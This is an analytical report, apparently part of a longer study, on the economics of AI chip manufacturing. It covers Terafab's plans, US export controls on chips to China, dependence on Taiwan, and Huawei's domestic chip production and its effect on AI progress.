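Engineers reduce the number of faults by finding their causes, adjusting a step and checking the next wafers. Each wafer spends months in the factory, so the full effect of a change is slow to appear, but engineers can get some results sooner by testing short sequences of steps. A busy factory gives them more wafers to learn from. In *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow (1994) studied memory chips from 1974 to 1992 and found that a company's costs fell by about 20 percent each time its total output doubled. At that rate, a company that has made 16 times as many chips as a rival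 has costs 59 percent lower.

Irwin and Klenow also found that companies learned three times as much from a chip they made themselves as from one made by a competitor, and that little of the learning carried over to the next generation of chips. A new company is therefore less disadvantaged if it enters at the start of a generation. The data are old and cover only memory chips, but they suggest that a newcomer should start with the newest process it can get instead of one that TSMC has already used for years.

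### Why AMD gave up its factories

A chip factory costs nearly as much half empty as full. Suppose one costs $20 billion, can process 40,000 wafers a month and is obsolete after five years, and that materials, power and staff add $5,000 a wafer. Each wafer then costs about $13,300 at full capacity and $21,700 at half capacity. If a foundry charges $20,000 for the same wafer, the owner has to use at least 56 percent of the factory's capacity to break even.

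The owner also has to match the foundry's yield. For 8-square-centimeter dies without repair, an increase from 0.1 to 0.15 defects per square centimeter eliminates the entire saving, even when the factory is full. A chip designer with its own factory has only its own products to fill it and learn from, while a foundry has orders from hundreds of customers.

AMD could no longer afford its factories in 2008. It had bought the graphics chip company ATI for $5.4 billion in 2006, and it lost $3.1 billion in 2008. In March 2009, it moved its factories into a new company, GlobalFoundries, which an Abu Dhabi state fund controlled. The fund invested $2.1 billion, a third of which went to AMD, and GlobalFoundries took over more than $1 billion of AMD's debt.

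After the separation, an agreement still required AMD to buy from GlobalFoundries. In 2012, AMD gave up its remaining shares in GlobalFoundries and promised $425 million for permission to have certain chips made elsewhere. The main benefit came in 2018, when GlobalFoundries abandoned its 7-nanometer process and AMD moved its most advanced chips to TSMC. AMD launched new processors in 2019 that took sales from Intel.

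Intel kept design and manufacturing together, and for decades this worked well. Its engineers tuned its chips and manufacturing processes to each other, and it sold enough PC processors to keep its factories running at capacity. Then its 10-nanometer process arrived about three years late. Intel had designed its next chips for that process and couldn't quickly move them to another company's factory, so the chips were delayed too.

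Intel has since tried to become a foundry, and its manufacturing division made an operating loss of $13.4 billion in 2024. In July 2025, the company warned that it might stop work on 14A, the process Terafab now plans to use, if it could not find a major outside customer.

Intel's position has improved since then. In July 2026 it said its 14A process was on track for high-volume production in 2028 (Shilov, 2026, *Intel commits to 14A mass production in 2028*). In November it announced its first outside customer for 18A, the process before 14A. Intel did not name the customer, which will use a version called 18A-P (Stan, 2026, *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer*). Intel had spent five years trying to sign an outside customer (Rojas, 2026, *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process*). Rojas also reports a larger deal to package chips for Microsoft with EMIB, Intel's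 rival to CoWoS.

Intel also misjudged how much capacity it would need, despite half a century in the business. It canceled factories in three countries and then ran out of capacity, according to *Intel's fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026). A factory takes years to build, so its owner has to forecast demand well ahead.

### Terafab's plans and progress

In January 2026, Elon Musk told Tesla's investors that the company needed its own factory to avoid a chip shortage he expected within three to four years, Teslarati reported. Tesla and SpaceX announced Terafab in March, and Intel joined in April.

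Terafab has two sites. Tesla broke ground in April on a research factory at its car plant near Austin. The factory for volume production will be in Grimes County, northwest of Houston. Its first phase should cost more than $16.8 billion and create 3,000 jobs, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces SpaceX Expansion In Grimes County* (2026). Texas is contributing a $30 million grant, and the project qualifies for a state incentive program. The finished complex would cover 100 million square feet, about nine square kilometers, and combine logic and memory production with chip packaging at one site.

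The whole project would cost $55 billion to $119 billion, according to state filings reported by Cape Fear Advisors. SpaceX can probably afford the first phase. Its AI business spent $7.7 billion on capital expenditures in the first quarter of 2026, according to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its stock-market listing. But $119 billion is more than six times the company's 2025 revenue.

Terafab will license the 14A manufacturing process from Intel, and Musk's team will build and run the plant, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Az Intel és Elon Musk közös Terafabot épít* (2026). *Tesla hires 17-year Intel veteran responsible for billion-dollar fab startups* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Tesla has hired Gary Jiang, who spent 17 years at Intel and specialized in starting up factories. But 14A is still unfinished, and Terafab would be starting up a new factory in 2028 while Intel was still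 learning to use the process itself.

In October, Musk told investors that Terafab could reach volume production in the third or fourth quarter of 2028, with "big error bars" on the date (Cherney, 2026, *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab targets 2028 for volume chip production, Musk says*). He also called the schedule "highly aspirational" (Tom's Hardware, *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite*).

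| Factory | Construction starts | Volume production | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Fab 18, Taiwan | January 2018 | Spring 2020 | About 28 |
| TSMC's first factory in Arizona | April 2021 | End of 2024 | About 43 |
| Rapidus, Japan | September 2023 | 2027 (planned) | About 48 |
| Terafab, Grimes County | Second half of 2026 | Second half of 2028 (target) | About 24 |

*Terafab's dates come from Manufacturing Dive and Cherney, the others from the companies' announcements.*

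Terafab would have to be faster than TSMC was in Taiwan, with a new team and an unfinished process. If it takes as long as TSMC's first Arizona factory, volume production will begin in the first half of 2030.

The schedule for the research factory looks just as tight. Musk wants a working test chip (a simple memory circuit that engineers use to tune a new process) by May or June 2027. SemiAnalysis expects the building to take 15 months and the equipment another six, which would put completion in early 2028. The first EUV machine should arrive in mid-2027 and could sit idle until the building is ready, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's Terafab will reportedly receive its first EUV tool from ASML*, which cites the journalist Tim Culpan's sources. To meet Musk's date, Terafab would need its cleanroom and machines earlier than these reports suggest, or an older process that doesn't use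 EUV light. An idle machine would also deprive the industry of capacity, since another chipmaker could have been using it.

HardverFokusz.hu reported in October that Terafab had begun ordering equipment from ASML and three other makers. When an analyst asked Musk whether SpaceX had ordered EUV machines, he thanked ASML for speeding up deliveries but did not answer directly, according to Cherney. Musk has promoted free-electron lasers as another source of EUV light, but Terafab will start with ASML's machines.

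TSMC's role in Terafab is in dispute. *Musk rejects rumors of TSMC takeover of Terafab* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Musk confirmed in October that the two companies had discussed working together, but denied that TSMC would take over the project and suggested that TSMC could sublease cleanroom space. According to HardverFokusz.hu, TSMC would not license its process but might help build and maintain the factory in return for leased capacity. Musk has said that Terafab will run the facility itself, which conflicts with TSMC's condition that TSMC operate any plant involved. A sublease could satisfy both if TSMC operated only its own part. But TSMC would then make chips for its customers in a building owned by Musk's companies, and Terafab would still have to master Intel's process alone.

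### Chips for robots, cars and satellites

Terafab lists three chips on its website. AI5 is for Tesla's self-driving software and its humanoid robot, Optimus, AI6 is for Optimus, and D3 is for data centers in space. *SpaceX and Tesla choose Texas for AI chip manufacturing plant* (Stimson, 2026) describes the output as chips for inference and for edge computing, which means running a model inside a device such as a car. None of the three is for training frontier models. Musk has said AI6 could also handle training, but SpaceX still relies on Nvidia for that work and plans a training cluster with 440,000 Vera Rubin GPUs.

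Terafab could still help frontier developers indirectly. TSMC and Samsung will make the first AI5 chips, with volume production due in mid-2027, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon's Terafab Is Moving at "Light Speed"* (2026). If Tesla later moved its orders to Texas, those foundries could use the freed capacity for other customers. SpaceX also expects its satellites to run inference for large models, which could leave more chips on Earth free for training. It hopes to start launching the satellites in 2028 at the earliest.

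Terafab's long-term goal is to produce one terawatt of computing hardware a year. If each chip and its share of a rack draw 1.25 kilowatts, as in OpenAI's Jalapeño systems, that means 800 million chips. With one 8-square-centimeter die per chip and a yield of 82 percent, Terafab would need about 15 million wafers a year. At the end of 2025, TSMC was making about 1.6 million 3-nanometer wafers a year. On the earlier assumptions, Terafab would also need about 350 EUV machines, eight times as many as ASML sold in 2024. The goal is therefore very little help in predicting what Terafab could deliver in its first few years.

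### The case for and against Terafab

Supporters' main argument is demand. Musk's companies already use a significant share of the world's contract chipmaking and could justify a factory of their own, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape*. The companies also say that using a single site would shorten the production cycle, the article reports. That should help engineers test new ideas faster. In volume production the gain would be small, because flying wafers to another country takes days and making them takes months.

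Supporters can also point to SpaceX's record of building quickly. SpaceX says it brought the first part of its Colossus data center online in 122 days, compared with about two years for a typical new 100-megawatt data center. But it used an existing factory building and GPUs that already worked. At Terafab it has to get more than a thousand manufacturing steps right, and many of the delays will come from faults that nobody has seen before.

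Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in November 2025 that doing what TSMC does would be extremely hard. Nvidia depends on TSMC, so he has good reason to praise it, but the yield figures support his claim. Intel employs thousands of experienced process engineers and still struggled for years.

Electrek's *SpaceX S-1 reveals Tesla's Terafab deal is far from done* (2026) objects instead that the partners had committed to very little. SpaceX and Tesla had agreed only on a general framework, with no financial terms, and Tesla and Intel were free to leave. Electrek suspects that Musk rushed the announcement to attract investors before SpaceX's stock-market listing. Since the article appeared in May, SpaceX has chosen a site and Intel has reaffirmed its part, so Terafab is now more solid. SpaceX still warns that the project may fail and says it will continue to buy much of its computing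 hardware from other companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX admits it can't find enough chips for orbital AI*.

Demand is a further risk. Terafab's website describes a future with a billion Optimus robots, and the space chips need a market for orbital data centers that does not exist yet. If either arrives late, the factory's owners will have to pay for unused capacity.

### What would make a factory pay

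Lower costs are a weak reason for a frontier developer to own a logic factory. In the $20 billion factory example, an owner that runs it at full capacity and matches TSMC's yield would make an 8-square-centimeter die for about $460 instead of $700. For a chip with two such dies, the saving would be about 2 percent of the $25,000 that Anthropic was expected to pay for an Ironwood TPU.

A shortage of chips is a better reason for a developer to build its own factory. If the foundries are sold out, the developer should compare the cost of making its own die with the profit from running one more chip, which could be thousands of dollars. Even at a yield of 4 percent, the example factory would produce about 1.25 million working dies a year, more than the million TPUs in Anthropic's 2025 agreement. Each die would cost about $5,100. No foundry could charge that much in normal times, but a developer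 short of compute might be willing to pay it.

But those dies are useless without memory, which is even scarcer. Intel's 14A is a process for logic, and Intel stopped making DRAM in 1985. The state announced that Terafab will produce memory but did not say where the process will come from. If Terafab can make HBM, that memory would probably add more to the world's supply of AI chips than its logic dies would. If it can't, it will have to compete with other buyers for memory.

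A chip factory also has to run near full capacity to keep its cost per chip low, and an efficient one makes more chips than a single frontier developer needs. Counting repaired dies, the example factory would produce about 25 million large dies a year. Nvidia sells enough chips to use a large part of that output, but OpenAI and Anthropic would use far less. Either would have to sell its spare capacity to rivals, as Intel is trying to do, or build a smaller and less efficient plant. Memory makers have kept design and manufacturing together because a few standard products fill their factories. A frontier developer could do the same only if its own demand grew roughly tenfold or more and stayed with a few chip designs for years. Until then, a long-term contract can secure a share of a foundry's output without the risk of owning an underused factory.

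## Export controls, dependence on Taiwan, and China's domestic chip production

A developer that designs its own chips, or even owns a factory, still needs suppliers in several countries, and governments can cut it off from them. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted Chinese AI companies' access to AI chips and to what is needed to make them. A war or blockade around Taiwan would have a similar effect on every developer in the world. China's response to the controls is the closest existing test of full integration, because Chinese companies have had to attempt nearly every step of chip production at home.

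### What the controls block

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the controls. Under the foreign direct product rule, they also cover many chips that foreign companies make with American technology. TSMC uses American machines and software, so it may need a US license to ship a chip from Taiwan to a Chinese customer.

| Target | Controlled since | Terms in December 2026 |
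|---|---|---|
| Finished AI chips | October 2022 | Case-by-case review up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, normally refusal above it |
| Foundry services | October 2022, tightened in 2025 and 2026 | Foundries must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip |
| High-bandwidth memory | December 2024 | License needed for memory stacks sold separately |
| Manufacturing equipment | October 2022, widened in 2023 | License needed for machines for advanced factories |
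| Compute rented abroad | November 2026 | License needed for chips in data centers that serve Chinese companies on a large scale |

*Simplified. BIS applies most of these rules to other countries under US arms embargoes too.*

For finished chips, BIS uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations a second × bits per number

The H200 can do 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,832. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review if a chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

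| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Within the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |
| Google Ironwood | 36,900 | 7,400 | No |

*Calculated from the manufacturers' specifications.*

The rule covers only chips that were on sale in the United States in January 2026, so a new design does not qualify, however slow it is. The exporter must also certify that US customers won't have to wait longer for chips, that the order won't divert foundry capacity from them, and that shipments to China will be no more than half of its US shipments of the same product. A laboratory in the United States has to test the chips first. Only exports from the United States qualify, so Nvidia has to bring the chips there from Taiwan and pay a 25 percent tariff when they arrive.

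Between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS approved the sale of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips out of the 3.4 million that companies had applied to sell, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent could each buy 75,000 from Nvidia. Even if all the approved chips were H200s, which carry less memory than AMD's, they would contain as much HBM as 430,000 of Nvidia's B300s. Large sales to China would therefore take a lot of scarce memory from US developers, and the condition on foundry capacity doesn't address this.

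In July, a US official told Congress that very few of these chips had reached their buyers (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). China's government then began to admit some, but it required companies to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25 and has since stopped shipping them, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not explain why. Reuters also reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had not approved large-scale imports. At an assumed $25,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy only 96,000 H200s, so either most of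 the 600,000 came from other sales or the figure is too high.

Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia chips in other countries. A rule in force since November 19 restricts this, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An exporter needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million TPP in total, or about 760 H200s. That is far fewer than a developer needs to train a frontier model. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a license, so the rule cannot have had much effect on the Chinese models of 2026.

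The same rule adds license requirements for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Commerce Department considers the risk of diversion there "higher-than-normal" (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Companies with US headquarters are exempt from these requirements if the exporter reports the sale. An American hyperscaler can therefore build in Malaysia more easily than a local cloud company.

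The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* extended U.S. export controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in December 2024. Chinese companies had expected this. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers that month. Huawei's main AI chip, the Ascend 910C, uses eight stacks, so that month's shipments could supply 875,000 chips.

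The equipment controls cover machines that make logic chips at about 14 nanometers or below and the more advanced kinds of memory. In 2023, BIS added more types of machines and extended the license requirement to 21 other countries under US arms embargoes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China. But Chinese chipmakers can still buy many older machines, and China accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024.

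### Chip designers still need a foundry

A chip design has little value without a factory that can make it, as Huawei found in 2020. Its chip unit, HiSilicon, designed phone chips for TSMC's most advanced process and had provided about a seventh of TSMC's revenue the year before. The United States then extended the foreign direct product rule to cover chips that foundries make for Huawei, and TSMC stopped supplying it that September. Huawei had no other foundry that could make its best designs. It did not sell a phone with a new advanced chip until August 2023, using a 7-nanometer chip made by the Chinese foundry SMIC.

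Huawei seems to have used another company to get TSMC to make dies for its AI chips. The research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B in 2024 and found a die made by TSMC. TSMC had supplied matching dies to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which denied any business with Huawei. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies wrote in March 2025 that government officials had told him TSMC made more than 2 million of these dies. SemiAnalysis later estimated 2.9 million. Each Ascend 910C uses two dies, so Huawei could make between 1 million and 1.45 million 910Cs from this stock.

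The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Foundries must now presume that any logic chip made at about 16 nanometers or below is a controlled data-center chip. JD Supra's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* describes three ways to overcome the presumption. In the first, a designer that BIS has approved or authorized attests to the chip's performance. In the other two, the foundry or an approved packaging company confirms that the finished chip is below a limit, initially 30 billion transistors.

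Chinese companies could therefore still use TSMC for ordinary chips. In 2025, Xiaomi launched a phone processor it had designed for TSMC's 3-nanometer process. The processor has 19 billion transistors, compared with 80 billion in Nvidia's H100.

The November 2026 rule narrowed these options for designers in China or with a Chinese parent company. TSMC reportedly paused shipments to Chinese designers afterward (Morales, 2026, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*). Foundries can no longer rely on a customer's own specifications to establish how powerful a chip is, so the rule also threatens chips for phones, televisions and cars.

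Export controls restrict American developers much less. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put Nvidia, Broadcom and Amazon on its first list of approved designers, and it has let many companies from allied countries count as authorized while they apply. *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (BIS, 2026) moved the deadline for those applications to December 31, 2026. But American developers that rely on TSMC have the same weakness Huawei had in 2020.

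### What could replace Taiwan

Taiwan still makes most of the world's leading-edge logic chips, 92 percent by Akimitsu's somewhat dated figure. An earthquake can stop production there for hours or days, but a blockade could stop it for much longer because Taiwan imports nearly all its energy and stores only about two weeks' worth of natural gas.

| Alternative | What it can make | When |
|---|---|---|
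| TSMC Arizona, first factory | 4-nanometer logic | Since late 2024 |
| TSMC Arizona, second factory | 3-nanometer logic | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Samsung, South Korea | Logic down to 2 nanometers | Now, with a Texas factory to follow |
| Intel, United States | 18A logic, then 14A | 18A now, 14A in 2028 |
| Amkor, Arizona | Advanced packaging | Early 2028 |

*Dates after 2026 are the companies' plans.*

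TSMC's Arizona factories could replace more of the logic supply for AI than their size suggests. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon spent about $7 billion on logic dies in 2025, equivalent to 350,000 wafers at $20,000 each. TSMC originally planned to process 20,000 wafers a month at its first Arizona factory, or 240,000 a year. If it had made only AI chips, the factory could have met about two thirds of the four companies' needs in 2025. But their needs have grown since, and their newest chips use 3-nanometer processes.

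Packaging would be a more immediate problem. TSMC made its first Arizona wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in October 2025, but they still had to go to Taiwan for CoWoS packaging. Intel can package chips in the United States with EMIB, but a chip designed for CoWoS needs a new package design first. TSMC expects only about 30 percent of its capacity at 2 nanometers and below to be in Arizona, even after it finishes all the factories it announced there in 2025.

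Besides TSMC, Samsung is the only foundry with long experience making leading-edge chips for outside customers. In mid-2025, TSMC had about 70 percent of all foundry revenue and Samsung about 7 percent, according to TrendForce. Samsung could not take over most of TSMC's orders even if every design suited its process. Intel has a modern process, but it uses most of that process's capacity for its own processors.

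If Taiwan's chip factories stopped, chips already in data centers would keep working, so developers would not lose compute at first. But a developer that had planned to triple its fleet in a year would end the year with a third of the chips it had expected. Developers that rent chips would be in the weakest position once their contracts ended, because cloud providers could keep scarce chips for themselves.

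An in-house design would not protect a developer if only TSMC could make it. Moving to another foundry means repeating everything from physical design onward, which takes 36 months on the illustrative schedule for a first chip. An experienced team with working software would be faster but would probably still face a long gap in supply. Nvidia's customers would have to wait too, although Nvidia could spread the cost of a new version over many buyers.

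A developer could prepare for an interruption in Taiwan's chip supply by designing a second version of its chip for Samsung or Intel. Suppose that costs $300 million and would save the developer $10 billion in a long interruption. It would be worth doing if the chance of such an interruption during the chip's life was above 3 percent. But the saving depends on having reserved capacity at the second foundry, since every other chip company would be trying to buy it too. Protection against an interruption is a better reason for OpenAI and Anthropic to talk to Samsung than a lower price.

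HBM comes mainly from South Korea, so a crisis confined to Taiwan would leave plenty of memory but very few logic chips. A developer with its own logic factory in Texas could then make the scarcest component itself. Today, that developer would still be short of memory. Terafab is therefore more valuable as insurance against such a crisis than as a source of cheap chips, but it will not provide that insurance until it can make and package good chips in volume.

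### How Huawei builds chips in China

Huawei is more integrated than any American AI developer. It designs Ascend chips, builds the servers and networking around them, writes the software and trains the Pangu models. SMIC fabricates the dies. In May 2025, the Financial Times reported that Huawei was also behind a group of new chip factories in Shenzhen, with ties to the equipment maker SiCarrier and the memory maker SwaySure. Huawei has denied some such links.

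SMIC makes 7-nanometer chips without EUV machines. It uses deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, whose light has a longer wavelength, and prints the finest layers in several exposures. Each extra exposure takes machine time and has to line up with the earlier ones, which raises costs and lowers the yield. In December 2025, TechInsights found that a phone chip was made on SMIC's next process, N+3. The chip was denser than SMIC's 7-nanometer chips but less dense than TSMC's 5-nanometer chips from 2020.

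Outsiders can only estimate how many AI chips this produces:

chips = wafers × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per chip

The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that SMIC's yield on Huawei's Ascend 910C had risen from about 20 percent to nearly 40 percent within a year. If SMIC set aside 60,000 wafers a year for the 910C, with 80 dies on each wafer and two dies in each chip, Huawei would get 480,000 chips a year at a 20 percent yield and 960,000 at 40 percent. Neither company publishes the yield or the number of wafers.

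Published estimates of Huawei's AI chip production vary widely. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the US Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 Ascend chips that year. Three months later, SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000. The two figures may not be comparable, because SemiAnalysis included chips made from TSMC dies. Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make 600,000 Ascend 910C chips in 2026.

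Memory may limit output more than logic does. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei had stockpiled 13 million foreign HBM stacks, enough for about 1.6 million 910C chips. CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, was preparing to make HBM, and SemiAnalysis expected it to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026. At eight stacks a chip, that is enough for only 250,000 chips a year once the stockpile runs out. Huawei announced its own types of HBM in September 2025 but did not name the manufacturer.

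Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that TechInsights had also taken apart samples of the 910C and found dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. At least in those samples, Huawei's best-known domestic AI chip was partly foreign-made. Counts of Ascend chips from 2024 and 2025 overstate what Chinese factories could make alone.

Each Huawei chip is also slower than Nvidia's. The 910C has a TPP of about 12,500, four fifths of the H200's and about a third of the B200's. Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 950, has a planned TPP of only 8,000, although its best version has more memory bandwidth. The drop in TPP suggests that Huawei had to design a chip that SMIC could make in volume.

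Huawei makes up for weak chips by connecting many of them, as Google did with its early TPUs. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Huawei 910C chips. SemiAnalysis calculated in April 2025 that the system had 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 rack but used 3.9 times the electricity, or 2.3 times as much per operation. China has plenty of electricity, so the number of chips is a greater obstacle than their energy efficiency.

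*China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), by Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, estimated that Huawei's total output of computing power was 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 and would fall to 2 percent by 2027, mainly because Nvidia's chips were improving faster. McGuire helped design US technology policy as an official and supports the controls. Even if Huawei made three times as much as he estimates, Nvidia would be far ahead.

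Chinese developers have wanted more Ascend chips than they could get. Reuters reported in 2024 that ByteDance had ordered over 100,000 Ascend 910B chips for that year but had received fewer than 30,000 by July.

### Which Chinese models used domestic chips

Huawei has published the most detailed evidence that developers can train large models on Chinese chips. It trained Pangu Ultra, a model with 135 billion parameters, on 8,192 Ascend chips in 2025, using 13.2 trillion tokens of text. A common rule of thumb gives the computation:

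operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

The result is about 10²⁵ operations, roughly half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Huawei then trained a larger model with 718 billion parameters on 6,000 Ascend chips and reported 30 percent utilization, the rate SemiAnalysis considers typical for Nvidia GPUs. But Huawei's own engineers did this work, and other developers know the hardware less well.

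iFlytek, a Chinese speech and language company, says it trained its Spark models on Huawei chips. China Telecom has made a similar claim for its TeleChat models. In January 2026, the developer Zhipu released GLM-Image, an image generator, and said it had done all the training on Ascend hardware. None of these was among the leading general-purpose models when it came out.

DeepSeek had less success. In August 2025, the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials had encouraged the company to use Huawei's Ascend chips for the successor to its R1 model. DeepSeek ran into unstable hardware, slow links between chips and weak software, and could not complete a successful training run even with help from Huawei's engineers. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference. The problems contributed to a delay. The account comes from unnamed sources, but its details are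 plausible. In training, thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly for weeks, so one fault can stop them all. For inference, an operator can divide the work among small groups of chips and replace a group that fails.

The payments company Ant Group reported in 2025 that it had trained a large model on a mixture of cheaper chips, which according to Bloomberg included Chinese ones. It put the cost of processing a trillion tokens at 5.1 million yuan, compared with 6.35 million on high-performance hardware. It also reported sudden jumps in the model's error when the hardware or the model's structure changed.

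The best-documented strong Chinese models used Nvidia chips. DeepSeek trained V3, the base for R1, on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips that Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. Moonshot also used H800s for Kimi K2 in 2025. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's export-banned Blackwell chips, perhaps outside China. It presents no evidence, so the claim is at most a lead for further research.

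### Why Chinese models are only months behind

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models on December 3, 2026. In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were six to seven months behind closed models in cybersecurity. These figures compare released models on particular tests, so they do not fully measure the gap between China and the United States.

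A gap of three to seven months is surprisingly small if Huawei produces only a few percent as much computing power as Nvidia. But Chinese developers also bought H800s while these were legal, and some obtained banned chips through smugglers, so the small gap can't be credited to domestic fabrication. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

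Other Chinese companies rented compute abroad. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore company, serves Chinese customers this way and that US authorities suspect it of diverting chips to China.

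Chinese developers also train their models on the outputs of stronger American ones, a technique called distillation, which reduces the compute they need to reach a similar level. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), a US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap between Chinese and American models has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much each factor contributes.

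Raschka calculated that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the closed models, twice as far behind as Kimi. Amazon designs its own chips and can buy from any supplier, so differences in chip supply alone cannot explain the ranking.

A clearer test will come in 2027 if the new rule on rented compute works, because Chinese developers will then rely more on the chips they already have and on what Huawei and its Chinese competitors can make. If the gap widens while they keep publishing good research and their access to American models' outputs stays the same, compute is the likely cause.

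### Did the controls slow China down?

Supporters of the controls can cite complaints from Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that a Chinese company had at most a 20 percent chance of overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years. He also said Chinese developers needed most of their compute just to serve customers, which left little for research.

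Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025. He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent in four years and that local companies had gained the talent and determination to replace it. Huang had a strong financial interest in ending the controls, but his argument doesn't depend on that interest. Before the controls, Chinese developers had little reason to choose a slower chip with worse software. Now Huawei has customers who cannot easily switch to another supplier, and their complaints help its engineers improve the product.

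China's government wanted its own chip industry well before 2022. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and included chips in its Made in China 2025 plan the following year. Its refusal to admit most H200s shows that it will now give up foreign compute to protect demand for domestic chips. Georgetown researcher Jacob Feldgoise, quoted in Technopolis News, gives the same explanation. If the United States lifted every control, China might still keep out many of the chips its developers want.

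The manufacturing record suggests that the controls slowed China. TSMC began volume production at 7 nanometers in 2018, and SMIC's first advanced 7-nanometer phone chip for Huawei went on sale five years later, in 2023. TSMC's 5-nanometer process dates from 2020, and SMIC had not quite matched it by the end of 2025. SMIC has kept improving but has not narrowed the gap with TSMC, despite generous state support and guaranteed customers. The most obvious reason is its lack of EUV machines.

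The controls could still prove counterproductive in the 2030s. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine that produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. If the project succeeds, China will have a source of EUV machines that foreign governments cannot cut off, which it might not have developed so soon without the controls.

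China's experience is only a rough guide for an American developer that wants to own more of the supply chain. Huawei and SMIC lacked the best machines, which SpaceX can buy from ASML for Terafab, but they had government money, a protected market and large stocks of foreign dies and memory. Even with that help, Huawei, which designs chips, systems, software and models together, remained dependent on its weakest manufacturer. An American developer gains more by keeping access to TSMC, ASML and the Korean memory makers than by replacing any one of them.

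## Converting cheaper or earlier compute into faster AI progress

If an American developer keeps its access to these suppliers and its own chip works well, it gets more compute for the same money, or the same compute sooner. A lower cost moves the developer ahead once, by a few months, after which it grows at its old rate. To grow faster every year, it would need a cost advantage that keeps increasing. Earlier delivery puts the developer ahead by roughly the number of months saved, even if its chips cost the same as anyone else's.

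### What a saving is worth in months

A developer that saves a fraction s of its costs can run 1 ÷ (1 − s) times as much compute for the same money. If its compute normally grows by a factor of g each year, the saving is worth:

months = 12 × ln(1 ÷ (1 − s)) ÷ ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. SemiAnalysis's estimates for Google's Ironwood TPU give two values of s, up to 30 percent for an outside customer and 44 percent for Google. OpenAI is the best-documented case for g. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) uses the electrical capacity OpenAI disclosed to estimate that the company's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025.

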